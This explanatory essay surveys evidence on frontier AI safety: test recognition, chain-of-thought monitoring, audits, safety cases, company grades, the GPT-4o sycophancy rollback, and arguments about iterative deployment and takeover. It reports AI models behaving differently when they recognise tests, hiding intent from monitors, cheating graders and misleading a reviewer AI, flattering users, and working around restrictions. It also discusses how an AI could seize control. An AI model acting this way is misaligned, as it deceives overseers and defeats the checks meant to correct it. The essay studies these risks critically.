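The effect on test results can be large. Suppose a model would do something harmful in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but it recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see harm in only one of every 10,000 tests. More generally, if the model recognises a share *r* of *n* harmless tests, the 95% limit on its failure rate rises from about 3/*n* to

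3 / (n(1 − r))

If *r* is 90%, the limit is ten times as high. If the model recognised every test, no number of harmless results would put a limit on the risk.

Nobody knows *r* precisely either. Developers can look for signs of it in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. A chain of thought can expose misbehaviour, as when a model writes that it is going to cheat, but a model can also leave its intentions out. One of OpenAI's six reports describes an unreleased model that passed along unauthorised instructions during training, including one to conceal cheating.

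If a company penalises a model during training for writing in its chain of thought that it will cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it. An innocent chain of thought is therefore only weak evidence of honesty, though a written plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem. OpenAI recommends that the automated graders used in training should not see the chain of thought for this reason, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds at which they would block further progress.

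Interpretability research examines the calculations inside a model to try to avoid relying on what the model writes. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. Developers can edit that direction to strengthen refusals, but anyone with the model's parameters can also use it to remove them. This is real understanding of one behaviour, but it depended on knowing what refusals looked like and being able to collect examples of them. Researchers can't collect labelled examples of an aim they don't know about.

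Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, began a more direct check at OpenAI in November 2026. Its team of six will spend four months assessing four claims, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
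- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are the right claims to test, because a model with a hidden aim would probably make at least one of them false. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

### Limiting the chance of severe failure

Anthropic describes the risk of catastrophe from its models in words such as "low". Its August 2026 Risk Report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reader could take "low" to mean one in 100 or one in a million, which would justify very different precautions.

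Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in one of its automated filters that it had missed for eleven months. It had based the earlier rating on better protection than existed. Models now do so well on Anthropic's best tests of whether AI can automate research that the tests are no longer informative. While models failed those tests, Anthropic could argue that they were too weak to be dangerous, but now it has to rely more on judgment.

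Anthropic mostly judges the safety of its systems itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers at Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. He also objects that the company left cyberattacks out of its main threats, and that it conceded some of his objections without changing its conclusions. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports earlier in the year, and Anthropic revised two of the reports during the process, so outside review can improve a report even when the final rating stays the same.

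Replacing words with well-supported numbers would be extremely hard. To be 95% confident that a model causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million tasks, a developer would need to run about three million tests without a disaster. If each test were a full day's work, running them one after another would take more than 8,000 years. Running them on 10,000 copies of the model in parallel would take 300 days, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. Researchers are working on ways to estimate rare failures from fewer tests, but they still need some idea of what the failure would look like.

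### AI that fixes other AI

Many alignment failures are already well known, and AI can help reduce them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built a team of AI agents to find ways of training models to behave better. Two of the three researchers work at or with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8 model. The agents worked on ten faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

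For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and proposed a method in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then spent about 30 minutes training a small target model on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again.

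The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have a share of one half. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they could not win by fixing only one narrow version of the fault. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

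On all ten faults, the leading method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually helped in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These checks are the strongest part of the study, since a method that merely taught the model to pass particular tests would probably have failed them. But the agents only reduced the faults and did not eliminate them. In two of the runs on flattery, they achieved only 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

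Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for each person.

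Another experiment came closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The researchers used the same kind of audit to choose the best result and to score it, which probably made the score too high. Sonnet 5 was only two points behind Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the usual rate. Success across such a small gap is little evidence that people or weaker AI could align a superintelligence.

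A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The true rate could be higher because the monitor may have missed some cases, even though the agents were not trying hard to avoid it.

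AI agents can improve what a benchmark measures, but someone first has to know that a fault exists and how to measure it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that on questions with no clear test, such as whether an argument for a model's safety is sound, AI could produce convincing work with mistakes that neither people nor other AIs notice. The developer would then wrongly believe it had solved the problem. This could happen even if the AI doing the research had no bad intentions.

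### Safety cases

A safety case brings the evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

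Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new coding agent. Its safety case might rest on any of three claims:

- The agent could not cause a disaster even if it tried. The evidence would be tests of its abilities.
- The company's safeguards would stop it. The evidence would be repeated attempts to defeat them.
- The agent would not try. The evidence would be tests of its honesty and studies of its internal workings.

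A company can often argue that a weak model is safe because it can't cause serious harm, and this is the easiest safety argument to support. It gets harder to defend as models get stronger, and it would be false for a superintelligence. The company would then need to rely on its safeguards and on the model's tendency to behave safely, which are much harder to verify.

Using several safeguards helps only if they fail for different reasons. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. But if a model that gets past one always gets past the other, they fail together once in 100.

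In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour.

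The proposed guidelines include checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, strengthening sandboxes by having models attack them, keeping records that agents can't alter, and using monitors that can pause a run automatically. They don't cover use inside the company or sale to the public. They would make accidents like the one in July less likely, but a developer could follow them all and still not know what its model is trying to achieve.

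By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It also trains frontier models without live internet access, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. These are sensible precautions for a company that doesn't fully understand its models, though OpenAI says they slow its releases.

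### Grades for the companies

The best-known comparison of companies' safety work is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators.

| Company | Overall grade | Change since winter 2025 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | None | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | Down from C+ | D+ |
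| Google DeepMind | C | None | D |
| Meta | D+ | Up from D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | Down from D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | None | F |
| xAI | F | Down from D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | Down from D | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

The last column covers companies' preparations for controlling AI that could threaten humanity, the weakest category across the industry. The reviewers acknowledged some constructive attempts but called them "entirely inadequate". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

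The grades measure company practice more than the safety of particular models, and a company can raise its grade by publishing a policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey. This may partly explain their low grades. The reviewers decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so a different panel might have graded differently. But even a generous panel would have struggled to give high marks for controlling superintelligence when OpenAI itself says alignment is unsolved.

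### Harm to people who already use AI

In October 2025, nearly three years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of a mental health crisis. It estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

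The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused these crises. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using AI, and some users may have turned to the chatbot because they were already ill. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use it.

In OpenAI's test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its product often responded badly. The company judged 77% of an earlier GPT-5 model's answers acceptable, and 91% after an update. We can't apply the remaining 9% to all users in crisis, because OpenAI chose unusually hard conversations. The clinicians who helped judge such answers agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so even experts don't fully agree on what a safe response is.

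In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. A later suit claims that the chatbot advised an Amazon engineer to stop taking medication for seizures, according to a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Conversation records can show what the chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to prove that the person would have been unharmed without it.

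According to its safety page, OpenAI was still adding protections for teenagers in October 2026. A company can therefore improve a product after selling it, but years of use by millions of people had not revealed the necessary protections beforehand. A chatbot's harms usually affect one person at a time, so its developer has a chance to correct them, whereas a superintelligence might cause a disaster too large to correct.

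### Is safety keeping up with capability?

AI capability has a common scale. METR had comparable scores for many models over several years, so it could report that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Safety has no such scale, so nobody can say exactly how fast understanding of it is growing.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI could start operating outside the company's control. Repeating the assessment with the same methods could show whether that risk was growing. But the risk might fall only because a company had built better barriers, or rise only because its models had become stronger, so a change in risk wouldn't directly measure how well AI safety is understood.

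The evidence suggests that safety knowledge is growing, but more slowly than AI capabilities. Developers can now automate repairs to known faults, and outside researchers can see more than they could a year ago. In the same period, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating, its best research tests stopped being informative, and OpenAI produced a stronger model that was less honest than its predecessor.

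Chen and colleagues suggest one reason the gap may widen. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took only about 30 minutes to train. More serious faults may appear only rarely, and only when an AI works on its own for days. Each attempted fix would then take much longer to check, while improvements in capability are often quicker to test.

They also propose training an AI to predict the faults of a new model from what developers knew about earlier ones. Companies could use the same idea to measure their own understanding. Before testing a new model, they would publish predictions of how often it would deceive users or exceed its instructions, then compare them with the results. If OpenAI had done this for GPT-6.1 Astra, we would know whether the company had expected the model's dishonesty.

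## Does releasing weaker systems teach developers to make stronger ones safe?

Releasing AI systems has shown developers faults that their own tests missed, and some of the lessons have carried over to later models. Nobody knows whether they would carry over to a system strong enough to defeat the people who built it. OpenAI has adopted iterative deployment as a principle, which means releasing gradually stronger systems to learn from their use. Critics reply that developers can't learn the most important lesson this way, because the first AI able to win a conflict with humans will have options that no weaker AI had.

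### OpenAI's argument

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI said it hoped to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations as far as possible by deploying weaker systems first. A gradual transition would also give people and governments time to see what AI does, adapt the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes were fairly low. That April, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* added that a developer can learn only so much in a laboratory, because it can't predict every way people will use or abuse its technology. If it offers the model through its own service, it can watch for misuse and add protections.

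In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* connected this policy to a view of how AI progresses. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers would learn little about the dangers of AGI from weaker systems, and could prepare only by treating those systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expected AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each how to make the next one safe. On this view, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

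Users can find faults in a chatbot, and schools can adjust to it, whatever later systems are like. But developers can learn from it how to make the next system safe only if the two fail in similar ways. OpenAI admits that the resemblance is imperfect, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also says it may one day have to limit a system to trusted users, or release only things the system has made.

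### Was GPT-2 an exception?

OpenAI's 2025 text gives GPT-2, a text generator, as an example of the company's old approach. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* says that in 2019 OpenAI at first released only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language on a large scale. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model that November.

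Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects that the release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. OpenAI released part of its work, watched what happened and then released more. Fortune (2025) reports his concern that the new account of GPT-2 favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Developers rarely have such evidence about a model nobody has used yet.

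Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, also defends the caution over GPT-2. The feared misuse didn't happen, but he points out that when people were demanding the full model, nobody understood what its impact would be. OpenAI also couldn't take back a version once people had downloaded it, so holding back the largest was its main control. Mowshowitz thinks a company can responsibly release a model faster if it can still withdraw it.

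### The GPT-4o episode

The best-documented case of learning from release began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started giving ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault got past the company's tests. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

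The new model looked good on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched it anyway because of the trial results, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was fully withdrawn about five days after it first reached users.

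Those five days led OpenAI to add tests for sycophancy and promise to block future launches over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good. It also learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. OpenAI could not have learned this by testing the model alone, because it was a fact about users.

But OpenAI didn't need a full release to find the sycophancy. A suitable test could have found it, and some testers had already noticed something odd. The small trial with real users misled the company because those users liked the sycophancy, and use is much less likely to reveal a fault people like than one that annoys them.

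This failure was also easy to see and reverse, because users could read the flattery and OpenAI still had the old version. If an AI behaved well until it had a chance to take control, users would have nothing to report beforehand, and once it acted, it might stop the company from switching it off.

Finding the fault didn't fix it either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss sycophancy in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that it was still a problem in August 2025 and that nobody could work out what was going wrong inside the models. A year later, Chen and colleagues' AI agents could reduce flattery but not eliminate it.

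### Do weak systems fail like strong ones?

The GPT-4o episode supports OpenAI's premise in one way. A much stronger model could also learn to flatter people if its developer rewarded it for answers people liked. Its flattery might be subtle enough to count as manipulation, but a developer who had seen the crude form would know to look for it. Some repairs also carry over to stronger models, as Chen and colleagues found when they tried theirs on larger ones.

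A more recent case is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, which OpenAI's tests had not predicted. OpenAI discovered the problem while a limited number of staff were using the model. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, improved the model's memory for instructions, and added a monitor that can interrupt the model. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor.

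OpenAI sees this as support for iterative deployment, because limited use exposed the problem before more people had access. But it is also evidence that a new system may fail in different ways from the last one. Earlier models had seemed obedient partly because they gave up easily. An AI that respects a barrier behaves just like one that is too weak to get past it, so a developer may not be able to tell which kind it has, even after years of safe use.

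OpenAI had already seen this model get around its restrictions before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but the lesson didn't protect the rest of the company either.

How closely weaker systems must resemble stronger ones depends on whether people can survive a failure. Suppose a new system has ten serious kinds of fault, and each independently has a 90% chance of having appeared in an earlier system. On average, developers will already know about nine of them, which is very good if they can repair any others after they appear. But there is only a 35% chance that they know about all ten, which is far too low if a single unknown fault could be fatal.

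Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He expects greater ability to make some safety methods stop working just as it makes failures more dangerous. Experience with weaker systems could also lose its value if developers change how AI learns. *Sharp Left Turn discourse* suggests that future AI may come from better learning algorithms, and that the change could happen in a single training run or gradually.

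*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* warns that past success in fixing visible faults is little evidence that developers can fix hidden ones. Developers can probably fix a problem if they can see it and keep working on it, so a disaster is most likely to come from a problem they can't handle this way, such as an AI that hides its aims.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares think the resemblance between weaker and stronger systems fails where it matters most. *A Closer Look at Before and After* distinguishes the period before AI is capable of killing everyone from the period after. They argue that developers can safely test an AI only in the first period, but its alignment must also hold in the second, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure.

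They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. We could let him play dictator of a small town first. But the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so we would learn little from his good behaviour there about what he would do with an army.

Developers could try to trick a weak AI into thinking it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for this is different from one that can recognise a real opportunity. To predict the stronger AI from the weaker one, developers would need a reliable theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more intelligent, which they don't have. Even a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions for centuries but fails close to the speed of light, and the only early hints were small anomalies such as an unexplained shift in Mercury's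 orbit.

*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* says this argument holds whether AI progress is fast or slow, because some system will be the first with a real chance of taking over. It says that alignment needn't be perfect, but that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time today might still cause a catastrophe once it could take over.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can safely run the decisive test in advance. Developers will therefore have to extrapolate from weaker systems, but their extrapolation could still be right. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, though they think AI developers understand their systems far too poorly to do so.

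### Near misses and help from AI

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online reply to the book, accepts that AI might take over but rejects the book's claim that it almost certainly would. It argues that developers never have to align a superintelligence directly. If they can trust an AI with research tasks that would take a person a year, they could ask it to build a successor they could trust with two-year tasks, and that successor could build the next. Each AI would only have to align one slightly stronger than itself.

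Many copies of a weaker AI could check a stronger one, for example by working together to grade its answers. They could also test it on forecasting questions about past events without revealing the outcomes. The post adds that 10,000 AI researchers working at ten times human speed could do far more alignment research in months than people have done so far.

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the company will need AIs to "iterate alongside us" to make enough progress on alignment. In 2025, the company acknowledged that using AI to align superintelligence was still unproven.

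Much depends on whether small errors grow or shrink as each AI builds the next. If each AI had a 95% chance of passing on the intended aims, ten handovers in a row would all succeed only about 60% of the time. According to the post, that chance should instead improve with each handover, because AIs that mostly follow instructions would build AIs that follow them more reliably.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to surpass the greatest human geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment. They argue that a human-level AI would find the problem as hard as people do. The post's author replies that thousands of trustworthy AIs, each able to do a year's research, might together be enough to solve it.

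A commenter on the post objects that Claude still cheats on hour-long programming tasks. People can often catch the cheating by checking whether it changed the tests, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a change to an AI had made it more trustworthy. Chen and colleagues' success doesn't answer this objection because, as they explain on Anthropic's alignment blog, they chose faults that public benchmarks could measure.

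Gradual progress might also give people a clear warning from an AI that tries to take over and fails. An exchange in *Contra Collier on IABIED* is about whether this would give people more than one shot at the problem. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that has only a 10% chance of taking over but tries anyway because it expects stronger AIs later. Nine times out of ten it would fail, and people would learn what they were facing. But if an AI waited until its chance was 95%, people would get that warning only one time in 20. And an AI that was almost sure to win would still be in a new situation, however many weaker AIs had already failed.

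A warning is also useless to people who can't interpret it. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe OceanGate, a company that took tourists to the Titanic wreck in a submersible with sensors on its hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. The submersible imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

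By contrast, NASA investigated the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, identified its probable causes, and later landed people on the Moon in six of seven attempts. AI developers are somewhere between these examples. Within days of withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI identified a likely cause of the model's sycophancy in the training rewards, but it couldn't say what had changed inside the model.

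Some researchers have become more optimistic about developers' chances of making stronger systems safe. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. If such optimism is based on how well today's models behave, it depends on much stronger models behaving similarly.

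### The Collingridge dilemma

Developers may also learn from releases too late. In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it's easy to change, but people don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that it's hard to change.

ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users, for example, would have been hard to study in a small trial. At the rate OpenAI estimated, a trial with 1,000 typical users would on average have included fewer than one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Across all ChatGPT users, the same rate amounts to hundreds of thousands of people, which is enough to study, but by then they were already using the product.

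Gradual release makes the dilemma less severe because a company can reverse one small change at a time. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in a day. It would have been far harder to take chatbots away from all the people and businesses that relied on them.

Release can also make the next system arrive sooner. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly as "a starting gun" for spending on AI. If a year of public use teaches developers how to make the next system safer, but also attracts investment that makes that system arrive a year earlier, they gain no extra time to use what they learned. In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment.

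### Could safety work make the first disaster worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that even successful safety work could do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but she will still fall. A fall now will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up may kill her, so we shouldn't give her the chalk.

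Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety work makes us expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

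Developers use iterative deployment to fix small faults, which makes people more willing to accept stronger systems. Iterative deployment is therefore open to the objection that we shouldn't do the safety work.

The conclusion depends on failure being certain. Suppose safety work postpones the first disaster until AI can do four times as much damage. If the disaster is still certain, the expected damage quadruples. But if the work also lowers the chance of a disaster to 20%, the expected damage falls by a fifth, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to become nearly perfect as AI grows more powerful, and that it will always rely on people who make mistakes. These are good reasons to worry about failure, but they don't show that failure is certain.

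They also consider the objection that developers would learn from the first disaster. They answer that if it's wrong to help with one climb, it's wrong to help with every later climb too. That answer is weak because a climber who learns from a fall may be much less likely to fall again. They admit they have no decisive argument against someone who expects one severe failure to end all climbing.

They are more sympathetic to measures that also reduce the damage if an AI fails. Handles on a rock face would help a climber go higher, but she could also grab them if she slipped. A monitor that can pause an AI works in a similar way. Their objection applies more strongly to changes that make an AI look safer without limiting the damage it could do.

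### Learning in private

Developers can learn from a model's use without selling it to the public. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model through limited internal use. But a company's staff include few teenagers in crisis, and they are less likely than some outsiders to use the model for fraud.

The public also learns only what the company publishes. OpenAI described the incidents with its long-running model in July 2026, several weeks after it began restoring access. Schools and governments can't adapt to a system they don't know about, so internal use can't give society the gradual transition that OpenAI promised in 2023.

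During a fast takeoff, a company might build several generations of AI before releasing any of them, so the first AI able to win a conflict with humans might never have been used outside the company.

### What would count against each view?

OpenAI said that its long-running model's failures had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. But counting every fault that use reveals in the method's favour would make that claim impossible to disprove. A fairer test is whether use reveals faults in time. There would be strong evidence against OpenAI's premise if a new system caused serious, irreversible harm in a way that earlier systems had given no sign of, or if a safeguard that had worked well on one model suddenly failed on the next. In 2023 OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, but it didn't say what kind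 of failure would show such a shift.

Critics accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making untestable claims. The company Mechanize complains in an essay, quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, that their book relies on vague theory and parables instead of evidence. Good behaviour by weak AIs can't refute their argument, and nobody will be left to confirm it if they are right.

A failed AI takeover should count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument if the AI had a real chance of taking control, and developers then found the cause and correctly predicted how stronger AIs would behave. Those developers would have the understanding that Yudkowsky and Soares say the field lacks. Outsiders can also check, with each new model, their claim that developers suppress faults without being able to explain them.

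The reply to their book makes a claim that could be tested sooner. Its author expects an AI trained to follow instructions on year-long research tasks to follow them on similar tasks, but accepts that it might learn to scheme instead. If developers caught such an AI secretly sabotaging routine research, they could no longer trust it to build its own successor.

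## Is it reckless to go ahead before alignment is solved?

People act recklessly when they knowingly expose others to a serious risk without a good enough reason. AI developers know that their work could end in disaster, and many experts think the risk is serious. It is harder to judge whether anything justifies that risk, because a successful superintelligence might save so many lives that waiting for it would also be deadly. The charge of recklessness applies more to building much stronger AI than to selling today's models.

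### What developers know

Someone who fails to notice a risk may be negligent but isn't reckless. Leaders of the biggest AI companies can't claim to have missed the risk from AI. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recalls that in 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10–25%. Both signed a public statement that year on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk is close to zero, could build the same systems without being reckless in this sense, though he would be negligent if he ignored good evidence against his view.

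Häggström compares AI developers to a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. An AI developer, unlike the driver, doesn't know the probability of disaster, may be risking eight billion lives, and hasn't asked for those people's consent. Häggström thinks each difference gives the developer more reason to hold back.

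Häggström is right about permission. Not knowing the probability is also a reason to wait, if waiting would help people estimate it. But AI could bring much more than five minutes' benefit, so the comparison works better for a single product release, the case he has in mind, than for a technology that might cure most diseases.

He also describes an earlier case, from before the first nuclear test in July 1945, when some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and concluded that this was very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report stated that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that more research was needed. The physicists had equations for how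 heat spreads through air, while OpenAI had no comparable theory of what its model might do.

### How large is the risk?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that experts' median estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. These estimates are opinions, as Paul Christiano has said of his own estimate of a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years.

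The argument behind such numbers starts from the claim that people can build machines, perhaps soon, that far surpass them in the skills needed to gain power. The next claim, known as instrumental convergence, is that almost any aim gives such a machine a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Unless developers give it the right aims, it may therefore come into conflict with people. Philosophers dispute parts of this argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for extinction risk from AI fail, poverty, global health and climate change may deserve more of the attention AI now gets.

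Every activity carries some risk, so critics of AI companies have to say how much risk is too much. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He doesn't treat this as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, the same reasoning could stop us from crossing a street because of a remote chance that doing so would set off a world war.

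The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and he puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying that limit to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases. The risks may not be independent, since surviving the first few releases would be some evidence that the next similar one is safe. But a limit per model still makes little sense when companies release several models a year.

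Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI with nuclear power. Nuclear plant operators have to show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely, and Russell thinks AI developers should have to meet a much stricter limit, because extinction would be far worse. US regulators use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Amodei's lower figure of 10%, spread evenly over a decade, is about 1% a year, or 100 times that benchmark.

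Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but nobody knows how to estimate the risk from an AI's hidden aims. That makes the comparison with reactors less useful for setting exact limits on AI risk. It doesn't help the developers' case much, though, because a company that couldn't calculate its reactor's risk wouldn't get a licence to run it.

### What other products must prove

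Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model. Some industries already work this way, but others began by selling products and fixing their problems later. The table gives the rules in the United States.

| Product | What the maker had to prove before sale | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Since 1938, that a new drug is safe, and since 1962, that it also works | A drug can't behave better because it is in a trial |
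| Aircraft | That the design meets detailed safety standards | Engineers understand why wings break and can bend one until it does |
| Early cars | Nothing under federal safety law until the late 1960s | A crash kills a few people, so a country can learn from thousands of crashes |

Today's chatbots are in some ways like early cars, because developers can improve them after accidents that harm a few people. Treating superintelligence the same way would be indefensible if its first serious accident could leave no chance to correct the mistake.

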